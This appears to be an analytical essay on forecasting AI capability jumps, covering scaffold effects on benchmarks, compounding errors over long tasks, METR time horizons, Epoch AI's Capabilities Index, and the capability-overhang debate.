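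The experiment also shows that scaffolds help more when a model has more room to improve. With the same five builders, GPT-5.4-mini gained 26 points on average and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 11. But on BigToM, where both models started at about 50%, Gemini gained slightly more. The scaffolds lowered Gemini's score by 2 points on a test where it had scored 98%, and by about 4 points on another where it had scored 82%. Gemini's smaller average gain seems to be due more to its higher starting scores than to strong models being generally unable to benefit.

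### Do stronger models need scaffolds less?

Many engineers expect models to outgrow their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), describes how this could happen as developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into the model. The researchers expect the division of work between model and scaffold to shift, but they do not expect scaffolds to disappear.

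Coding tests give the idea some support. GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores differed by 15 to 30 points between scaffolds, while the differences in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* were mostly a few points. Part of the narrowing may come from the scaffolds rather than the models. Many early scaffolds were experiments, and engineers have since copied what worked, so today's scaffolds are probably more alike.

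The GAIA study tested Starace's prediction that stronger models would show smaller gaps between scaffolds, and found that it did not hold overall. It did hold within Anthropic's family on the easier questions, once interrupted attempts are left out. The best and worst scaffolds were 25 points apart for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus did well on the easy questions in any scaffold, but on the hard ones it had room to improve and enough ability to make use of a plan. Haiku often lacked that ability, and got only 23% of the easy questions right in the plan-first scaffold.

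A scaffold probably helps most on tasks that a model can nearly do. A much weaker model cannot follow the scaffold's procedure, and a much stronger one would succeed without it. As models improve, the tasks that a given scaffold helps with get harder, so the scaffold will look less and less important on a benchmark with fixed tasks.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) shows how much the interpretation of the results depends on the measure. Rodionov ran two OpenAI models on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, in a general scaffold and in one written for these games. The specialised scaffold contained no rules or solutions for any game. It organised the model's observations by level and attempt, required a written account of how the game works, and restarted the game after a loss. Scores combine levels completed with the number of actions used, up to a maximum of 100. These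 scores are not comparable with Astra's, because ARC Prize tested Astra on a different, semi-private set of games. The last column shows how much of the gap to 100 the specialised scaffold closed.

| Model and reasoning effort | General scaffold | Specialised scaffold | Gain in points | Share of shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.57 | 53.19 | 25.62 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.45 | 71.11 | 20.66 | 42% |
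| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.81 | 92.24 | 21.43 | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.59 | 97.85 | 8.26 | 79% |

The specialised scaffold adds far fewer points to the strongest configuration's score than to the weakest's, but it removes more than twice as large a share of the shortfall from 100. Going from 90 to 98, for example, removes four-fifths of the shortfall. This share is closer to what a firm cares about if a person has to fix each failure. The specialised scaffold also used more computation, about 7 times as much in the first row and 1.7 times as much in the last by Rodionov's price-weighted count, so some of the gain may come from that rather than from better organisation.

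### What a one-day change can do to a score

Replacing a scaffold takes almost no time, so nearly all of the gain counts as a jump under the earlier formula. On a benchmark that had been rising by 2 points a month, a 14-point gain in a day would put the score seven months ahead of trend, and a 3-point gain would put it six weeks ahead. The evidence makes a 14-point gain plausible when the old scaffold suited the model badly or wasted context on a long task. A 3-point gain is more typical of a switch between two good coding scaffolds in 2026.

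Switching to a better scaffold can produce a jump for the user, but it is a jump for the field only if nobody was already using that scaffold. A firm that moves its agent from OpenCode to OpenHands may see its success rate multiply while the best score anyone has achieved with that model stays the same. Published records mix these two kinds of jump. If a chart compares one model in its developer's best scaffold with an older model in a plain loop, part of the step between them comes from the scaffold.

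Some of these changes are very small. Hao and colleagues found that some agents repaired the code but saved their changes in a way that left the submission empty. Adding a check before submission raised the success rate by over 2%. Rodionov changed one instruction in the general scaffold, telling the model to stop and report when it was unsure instead of continuing to work. A script then prompted it to continue without giving any advice. Scores rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points on ARC-AGI-3, but changed by between −1.5 and +2.3 points on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks.

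As that last result shows, a one-day gain on one benchmark is not necessarily a gain in general ability. Finding the right change also takes longer than installing it. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study, according to Starace. The strong models in *AI4AI at Test-Time* worked faster, but they had 195 questions with known answers to test their ideas on. Most firms have no such set for their own work, so they cannot easily tell whether a new scaffold has raised their success rate by 10 points or lowered it by 5.

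## Why small gains per step can look sudden on long tasks

A better scaffold may add only a few points to a score, and a new version of a model may make only slightly fewer mistakes per command than the last. On a long task, gains this small can turn an agent that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. This happens because the chances of getting each step right multiply over the task, although real agents fit this calculation only partly.

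### How errors compound

Suppose an agent must get all *n* steps of a task right, and gets each one right with probability *q*. If its mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability *qⁿ*. On a task of 50 steps, an agent with 95% accuracy per step succeeds about 8% of the time. With 99% accuracy it succeeds about 61% of the time, and with 99.8% about 90%. A gain of less than 5 points in accuracy per step therefore raises success on the whole task by more than 80 points.

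Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate *s*:

*number of steps = ln(s) / ln(q)*

For a 50% chance of success, this gives a task length of about 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 346 at 99.8%. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps. If a model improves from 98% to 99% and then to 99.5%, its progress looks slower on a test of single steps, but the length of task it can handle roughly doubles each time.

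Here is an invented agent whose error rate halves every six months:

| Month | Errors per step | Steps at 50% success | Success on 5 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 4 | 42% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 8% | 8 | 66% | 1.5% |
| 12 | 4% | 17 | 82% | 13% |
| 18 | 2% | 34 | 90% | 36% |
| 24 | 1% | 69 | 95% | 61% |
| 30 | 0.5% | 138 | 98% | 78% |

Success on the 50-step task rises by 1.5 points in the first six months and by more than 11 in the next six. A forecaster using a straight line through the first two values would expect the later gain to take about 45 months, so getting it in six would look like a jump of 39 months. The number of steps at which success is 50% doubles at a steady rate throughout, so that measure shows no jump.

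If the error rate falls at a steady pace, long tasks start improving later than short ones but then improve about as quickly. The 50-step task takes just over two years to go from 10% to 90% success. A 500-step task would take about the same time, but would start about 20 months later. Its improvement seems more sudden only because its success rate stays longer at levels too close to zero for anyone to notice it rising.

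### When mistakes spread and when agents fix them

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant during a task and that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with an exercise that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

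Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier answers. With a fully correct record, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the models made next. Qwen3 models with extended reasoning switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. So training in reasoning may stop one mistake from leading to others, as well as raising accuracy on each step.

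Without that protection, success can fall much faster than the formula predicts. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) had agents follow a hidden chain by calling a tool that revealed one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of attempts on chains of 8 links. If errors were independent, it would have succeeded in about 76% of attempts on 16 links (0.87 × 0.87), but it succeeded in only 13%. Judging by the rates, there were probably only about 15 attempts at each length, and most of the nine models were old or small. Some of Mittal's other figures are hard to reconcile. For example, an average accuracy of 61% per step should give about 2% success over 8 steps, but the paper projects 42%.

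Pai and Xian (2026) report a better result on a much longer task in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. They had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a short code, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers correctly from call to call. At 99% accuracy per call, it would have succeeded about 14% of the time. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer, 21 were correct, which implies about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs produced no answer, some because the researchers had abandoned them during development. Counting those as failures gives a 20% success rate and implies about 99.2% accuracy per call.

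The model managed this only when the scaffold gave the model's earlier reasoning back to it in the right form. When Pai and Xian put the same words in a different part of the prompt, runs usually failed within the first 24 calls. This is another small scaffold change with a large effect, which compounding helps explain because the change affects every step.

Checks and retries can bring similar gains. Suppose an agent has 95% accuracy per step, a test catches four-fifths of its mistakes immediately, and the agent gets one more try whenever the test fails. It now fails at only 1.2% of steps, and its success rate on 50-step tasks rises from 8% to 55%. With the same test, an agent with 99% accuracy would go from 61% to 90%. Adding the test therefore produces a large gain but makes the next improvement in the model look smaller. Going from 95% to 99% accuracy per step would raise the success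 rate by 53 points without the test, but by only 35 with it.

A test after every step works like a higher *q*, so it moves the curve towards longer tasks without changing its basic shape. The curve becomes flatter when a mistake no longer ruins the whole task, because extra length then lowers the chance of success less than the formula predicts. For example, a coding agent at step 40 may find and fix a fault it introduced at step 12, and a report with one weak paragraph may still be good enough to send.

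### All-or-nothing scoring

The scoring rule can also make steady progress look sudden. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated computer network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. An evaluator can report the average number of steps an agent completes or the share of runs that complete all 32. The invented figures below compare the two measures, assuming that all steps are equally difficult and a run ends at its first failure.

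| Success per step | Average steps reached | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |

The average number of steps completed more than doubles from the first row to the second, but an evaluator who made ten attempts with each agent would probably see no complete run from either. Tracking the average would let the evaluator detect progress earlier. The average is less reliable when steps differ in difficulty, because one hard step can stop every run at the same place for several model generations. It may barely move until a model gets past that step, and then rise sharply.

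Researchers had a similar dispute over "emergent abilities" in 2022 and 2023. Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities appear abruptly as models grow and are hard to predict from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the scoring might create some of these jumps. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit sum and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy per digit rises from 60% to 90%, its score rises from 8% to 59%. A score based on the share of correct digits would rise only from 60% to 90%. Forecasters therefore have good reason to track partial scores, but the jump is still real for someone who needs the whole sum to be right.

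### How steeply success falls on METR's tasks

Researchers can test how closely agents follow the formula by plotting success rate against the time each task takes a person. If success simply compounds across steps, the curve falls steeply. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data fitted this pattern fairly well. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Doubling a task's length then squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds at 50% of one-day tasks succeeds at 25% of two-day tasks.

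The model also implies that agents are highly reliable only on very short tasks. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour would have a horizon of about 20 minutes at 80% success and less than a minute at 99%. Nobody has good data on horizons at very high success rates. Kwa, a lead author on METR's original study, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of the tasks themselves.

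METR's curves are flatter than pure compounding predicts. In its original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), models' 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons, whereas Ord's model predicts about 3 times. In 2026, Ord concluded instead that agents' risk of failure declines as a task goes on. If he is right, an agent that gets through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second, which would be encouraging.

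*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve cannot establish that an agent's risk of failure declines during a task, because tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing in each minute on half of all tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. It succeeds at 63% of ten-minute tasks on average. If every task had the same constant risk, that 63% would imply 6% success on one-hour tasks, but the actual average is 27%, nearly all of it from the easier half. The combined curve makes the risk appear to decline during a task, even though it stays constant within each one.

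Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish between the two explanations. If success depends mostly on which task the agent gets, two attempts at one task will usually end the same way. Using METR's records of repeated attempts, Zhao found no evidence that risk declines within tasks. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, risk seemed to rise. That finding depends on several assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and in the newer data it disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that people completed while being timed.

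For adoption, the shape of the curve matters more than its cause, because a firm's tasks also vary in difficulty. If the curve is flat, better models will bring modest gains on tasks of nearly every length. If it is steep, the gains would be concentrated in a narrow band of lengths, and an agent could go from useless to useful fairly quickly for someone whose work fell within that band.

### Workers' ratings of ordinary text tasks

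Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested which of these patterns applies to ordinary work. They call the steep case "crashing waves" and the flat case "rising tides". The study's July 2026 revision uses 60,845 ratings of answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

The tasks came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. The researchers kept tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time, then had GPT-5 write specific examples of them. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that each example was realistic and reported how long it would take. They also rated answers from five models without being told that AI had written them. They gave 60% of answers at least 7 out of 9, which meant that a manager would accept the answer without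 edits. Only 27% received a 9, which meant that the answer was better than an average worker's output.

Mertens and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve:

*log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(task duration)*

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The slope, β, is the change in log-odds when a task takes ten times as long. It was −0.27 for the workers' ratings and −1.08 when the researchers fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data. If the success rate starts at 60% (log-odds of 0.41), making the task ten times as long lowers it to 53% (0.14) with a slope of −0.27, and to 34% (−0.67) with a slope of −1.08.

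The difference may be even larger for individual models. METR found that a model's 80% horizon is 4 to 6 times shorter than its 50% horizon, which implies a slope of about −1.8 to −2.3 on this scale. Zhao's fit for GPT-5 on METR's older data implies about −2.6. The figure of −1.08 may come from pooling strong and weak models, which can flatten a curve, but Mertens and colleagues don't say how they calculated it. Pooling affects their own results less, since their curves for individual models were mostly no steeper than the pooled one.

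| Curve | Success on a task ten times longer, starting from 60% |
|---|---|
| Pure compounding | 0.6% |
| METR's tasks, individual models, from the gap between horizons | 13–20% |
| METR's tasks, as Mertens and colleagues fitted them | 34% |
| Workers' ratings | 53% |

In the same ratings, frontier models from 2025 did better than those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount at every task length, with slopes of −0.28 and −0.27. Larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks. Slopes ranged from −0.39 for personal care and service to values indistinguishable from zero in about half the occupational groups, but none was close to METR's.

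All-or-nothing scoring doesn't necessarily produce a jump. The workers judged whether each answer needed edits, which is a pass-or-fail threshold, yet success changed gradually with task length and between model generations. A threshold produces a sudden change only if many tasks lie just below it at the same time. These tasks seem to have varied widely in difficulty, even at the same length.

### Why a short doubling time can mean slow progress

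At every task length from 5 minutes to 24 hours, the success rate of frontier models rose by between 7.9 and 10 percentage points a year. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continued, success on most of these tasks would reach 88% to 97% by 2030. The researchers treat this as an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow.

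The same data give a time horizon that doubles every 2.7 months. This sounds faster than METR's estimates, but Mertens and colleagues prefer the annual gain as a measure of speed, because the doubling time also depends on how steeply success falls with task length. In their model of frontier progress, the log-odds of success fall by 0.31 for each tenfold increase in task length and rise by 0.41 a year. Doubling a task's length therefore lowers the log-odds by 0.31 × log₁₀(2), or 0.093. Models gain that much in 0.093/0.41 of a year, which is 2.7 months.

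With a slope of −1.08 and the same annual improvement, the doubling time would be about nine and a half months. A flatter curve gives a shorter doubling time because a small rise in success greatly increases the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. If the curve were almost level, even a very small improvement would give a doubling time of days.

Following one task over time is more informative. At 0.41 a year, a task would take nearly seven years to go from 20% to 80% success. On METR's tasks, a slope of about −2 and a horizon that doubles every four to seven months imply that the same rise would take about 1.5 to 2.7 years. The ratings therefore suggest much slower progress on any given task, even though their doubling time is shorter. Even the steep case takes more than a year. MIT FutureTech's own summary, *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities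 could overtake*, describes METR's pattern as a rise from almost no success to almost complete success over a few years.

### What the ratings say about agents

The study tested models without tools or a loop for correcting mistakes, so it did not test agents. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, in about 150 words, and the instructions limited answers to 700 words. The study excluded work that required opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people.

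Task duration is the time a person would need, but the model wrote one short answer whether that was ten minutes or three days. Longer tasks may therefore not have required many more dependent steps from the model. If so, the curve would be fairly flat even if errors compounded strongly for agents doing the full job. The word limit could have made the curve steeper by making long tasks harder to answer well, but it was probably not a major constraint, since 84% of answers had fewer than 600 words.

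Mertens and colleagues considered several other explanations for the difference from METR:

- METR's data include tasks that take only seconds, which models nearly always complete. Leaving out the shortest tasks changed METR's slope only from −1.08 to −0.99.
- Workers may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve. To account for the whole difference, their estimates would have to be wrong by a typical factor of 5.5.
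- Combining models or occupations may hide steeper curves. Separate curves for each were still much flatter than METR's.

They think the kind of task is more important. METR's tasks mostly have definite answers, such as finding a subtle bug, whereas many of the O\*NET tasks can have several acceptable answers. This seems plausible, but subject matter alone cannot explain the difference, because the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was only −0.29. A more likely reason is that METR's agents had to produce work that passed an automatic check, and one early mistake could make it fail, while a worker reading a short answer may forgive or miss a small mistake.

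METR's tasks are also a limited guide to agents in firms, because they have a clear scope and need little outside context. METR scores each task's messiness on 16 factors, and according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average score is 3.2 and no task scores above 8. An agent that has to find out which of three spreadsheets is current, or wait for a colleague's decision, could have a steeper curve than either study found. The curve could also be flatter if colleagues caught the agent's mistakes along the way.

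METR does not appear to have published a reply to the study. *Rising Tides*, a blog post about an earlier version, objects mainly to readers who took the study as evidence of general automation, and notes that the study itself forecast that near-perfect performance on most text tasks was years away. This correction is fair but not relevant to the slope.

A better test would give agents the same task at several lengths and repeat each attempt, as Zhao proposes. An agent might prepare a company's accounts for one month, then three, then twelve, with the same tools and the same standard for accepting the result. Researchers could then see whether success falls because the work is longer or because longer tasks tend to be harder in other ways. They could also insert mistakes to measure how often the agent recovers.

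## Whether capability has jumped from one model release to the next

Success on one long task can rise sharply while models improve steadily, so a jump on a single task is weak evidence of a jump in the models. Measures that cover many tasks over several years, such as METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, are more informative. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before, but it is less clear that either has ever jumped at a single release.

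### METR's time horizons

The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models, rounded because the uncertainty is large. Most of the figures come from Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
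| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The growth rate depends heavily on where the trend line starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, those rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. A forecaster starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours would expect about 44, 83 or 206 hours a year later. METR calculated the rates in January 2026, before a correction in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the fastest rate is probably a little too fast.

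Some of the acceleration may come from the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the tenfold rise between Claude 3 Opus and o1 falls in that flat stretch, so it reflects a smaller gain in capability than it suggests. The flat stretch doesn't explain the later pace, because the horizon was entirely above 30 minutes from o1 to Opus 4.6, when it doubled about every three and a half months.

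The best candidate for a jump in the series is Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The time horizon rose from 5 hours to 12, or about 1.26 doublings. At 196 days per doubling, that is eight months of progress, which puts Opus 4.6 between five and six months ahead of trend. At 89 days per doubling, it is only about one month ahead. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that on 14 January she had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 covered more than half of the doublings she expected within weeks of that prediction.

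But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 hours to 66. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models in a similar way, so Opus 4.6 is very probably better than its predecessor. How much better is hard to say. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that it was slightly above the trend for the 50% horizon, and on or slightly below the trend for the 80% horizon. A jump that appears at one success rate and disappears at another is not robust. (Many users did report a sudden change in coding agents in December 2025, when the measured horizon had only moved from about five hours to six.)

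### The ceiling at 16 hours

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that tracks the series, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Estimating a model's horizon requires both tasks it completes and tasks it fails, and the latest models fail few of METR's tasks.

An evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 shows how such a ceiling arises. METR calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that did as well on every task as the best real agent had done on it. That horizon was only about 10 hours, or 15.5 after METR removed some tasks that seemed faulty. METR has since added longer tasks, but Mythos Preview is already at the limit of what the new set can measure.

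The estimates are also unstable because there are too few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes could considerably raise a model's estimated time horizon. For models more capable than Mythos, METR could miss a real jump or mistake a small gain for one.

METR has also had trouble forecasting how fast models improve. In the same evaluation, it extrapolated from OpenAI's past models and got an upper estimate of 13 hours and 25 minutes for April 2026. Mythos Preview passed that in March. The comparison is imperfect because the forecast was for a different developer's models and used an older set of tasks, but the actual pace roughly matched an extrapolation that METR had called aggressive.

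In November 2026, METR published an update with harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. The exponential trend continues for some capabilities, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

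Two other reports from that month suggest that models' performance on real work lags behind their benchmark results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on the length of real research tasks that its models complete 80% of the time. From June to October, that length grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two had the highest scores on its Capabilities Index.

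### A jump in level or a steeper slope

A new technique can raise performance once, after which progress continues at its old rate, or it can raise the rate itself. A one-time gain brings every later milestone forward by the same number of months, while a faster rate brings distant milestones forward by more than near ones. A forecaster can tell the two apart by extending the old trend and checking whether the gap between it and actual performance stays constant or grows.

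Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is better suited than METR's series to showing whether capability has jumped between releases, because it combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale instead of depending on one set of tasks. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The earlier rate was therefore about 7.9 points a year, or 0.66 a month.

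The largest recent case is o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The best score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 135.9 when o1-preview came out in September. At the earlier rate, those 5.9 points represent nine months of progress:

*5.9 / 0.66 − 3 = about 6 months ahead of trend*

At the later rate of 1.25 points a month, the same rise puts o1-preview less than two months ahead of the trend. This comparison is partly circular because o1-preview itself helped make that trend steep.

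The next table extends the earlier rate from June 2024 and shows how far each model was above it. The scores come from different editions of the index, which can differ by about a point. Astra's score is from Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Model | Date | Score | Earlier trend | Lead in points | Lead in months of earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
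| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.9 | 132.0 | 3.9 | 6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 133.9 | 8.4 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 139.2 | 10.8 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 147.8 | 18.2 | 28 |

The lead more than doubled after o1, whereas it would have stopped growing once reasoning models arrived if they had brought a single jump. Even excluding everything up to December 2024, the index rose by about 13.5 points a year, so the slope seems to have changed.

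The six-month jump is less certain because June 2024 was a low starting point. GPT-4 had scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the best score rose by only about 4 points over the next 15 months. Measured from GPT-4, o1-preview was nearly three months behind the earlier trend, so some of its gain was probably delayed progress rather than a jump. But GPT-4 may have been unusually far ahead when it came out, in which case measuring from it understates the jump.

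A more formal test also supports a change in slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures, including the index and the logarithm of METR's horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models.

An average can still hide jumps in particular fields. Astra leads the overall index and set a record of 170 on the index's mathematics version, but it scores 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A programmer who switched from Fable 5.1 to Astra because of the overall score might see no improvement.

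The rate of improvement at Anthropic may have changed a second time around October 2025. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated in November 2026 that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate, could also explain the results from public models alone. Results from unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain, because capability kept climbing after the supposed jump.

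METR thinks most of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps build better AI), METR found that additional computing power did not explain the acceleration. A single breakthrough or a hiring spree might have started it but would not explain why it lasted. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of AI's share from the public version, so outsiders have to take that estimate largely on trust.

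### How developers train scaffold techniques into models

Chain of thought began as a prompting technique, and researchers then built scaffolds that collected many such attempts and chose among the answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview to reason at length before answering, so users no longer had to ask for it.

This training used very little compute at first. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers had been using about 100 times as much compute on the main training run as on all later training. The new methods gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the compute in the main run. In Epoch AI's example, a developer could cut spending on the main run from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on later training.

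The slope changed because the later training was such a small part of the budget that developers could expand it very quickly, perhaps tenfold every four months, without greatly increasing the total. They still had to build training tasks and run experiments at each scale, which spread the gains over several releases. OpenAI expanded this training on a smaller model than GPT-4.5 because that was easier and faster, and the result was GPT-5.

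Tool use has developed in a similar way. A developer can collect transcripts in which a model uses tools well and train the next model to imitate them. The developer can also have a model attempt tasks with tools in a simulated workplace and reward the attempts that succeed. A model trained this way may plan its work, check results and recover from errors without a scaffold that prompts it to, so a simple loop is often enough.

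DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes this process in a current model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built imitations of common business software and turned failures reported by its staff into training tasks. It made coding tasks from public software projects and from its employees' sessions with coding agents. It also ran reinforcement learning in several scaffolds, including OpenCode, Pi and multiple versions of Claude Code. DeepSeek then tested the finished model in eight configurations, changing only the scaffold:

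| Scaffold | DeepSWE, % solved | Terminal-Bench 2.1, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-swe-agent | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness, minimal | 72.6 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness, standard | 70.5 | 85.8 |
| Claude Code | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC mode | 67.6 | 85.8 |
| Pi | 66.2 | 86.1 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 84.1 |
| OpenCode | 65.5 | 85.0 |

The two simplest scaffolds did best on both benchmarks, so the model did not need the extra features of the elaborate ones for these tasks. The simple scaffolds may have suited the model partly because DeepSeek did much of its training in the minimal version of its own harness.

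DeepSeek's previous Flash model scored 54.4% on DeepSWE and 82.7% on Terminal-Bench. On DeepSWE, the new model beats its predecessor by 11 points even with its worst scaffold, so the new release mattered more than the choice of scaffold. On Terminal-Bench, the 8-point gain between models is not much larger than the 6.5-point gap between scaffolds. The new model is bigger and has a different design, so training with tools does not account for the whole improvement.

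Subagents have so far been mainly a feature of scaffolds, but DeepSeek is now also trying to train the model itself to work with other agents. A lead agent learns to hand parts of a task to other agents, and the reward depends on the result, on how much the agents delegate and communicate, and on how quickly they finish.

When a new model learns techniques that scaffolding used to supply, the size of the jump depends on what scaffolding the user already had. Suppose an old model completes 50% of a firm's tasks in a plain loop and 60% in a carefully built scaffold. Its successor has learned the scaffold's techniques and completes 65% in either. A firm with the plain loop gains 15 points on the day of the release, while a firm with the scaffold gains 5. The best available performance also rises by 5 points, because the scaffold had already provided the other 10.

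### The dispute over hidden capability

People who expect sudden progress often argue that existing models have a large capability overhang, meaning they could do much more than developers have so far got out of them. One better scaffold or training method might then release a lot of ability at once. Aschenbrenner's idea of unhobbling rests on this argument, and some cases support it. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on the scaffold. In early 2025, Perplexity took about two weeks to produce a rival to OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. Perplexity's agent scored about 21% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, against about 27% for OpenAI's. Perplexity had little time to train a model, so most of its agent's performance probably came from the scaffold.

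Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, took the opposite view of software work in 2025. He thought outside scaffolding had added extremely little to general autonomous programming, though it may have helped more with narrow jobs such as writing low-level code for AI chips. A team that wanted a better coding agent would usually have gained more by waiting for the next model. Greenblatt agreed that elaborate scaffolds could help in principle, but he expected a few general tools and a lot of reinforcement learning to provide most or all of the benefit. He thought this might change once AI systems wrote many scaffolds themselves, which researchers have since begun to try.

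DeepSeek's results on DeepSWE and METR's failure to find an advantage for commercial coding products both fit his view. But his argument is about what outsiders can do with scaffolds. There could still be a large overhang that only the developer can release, through further training.

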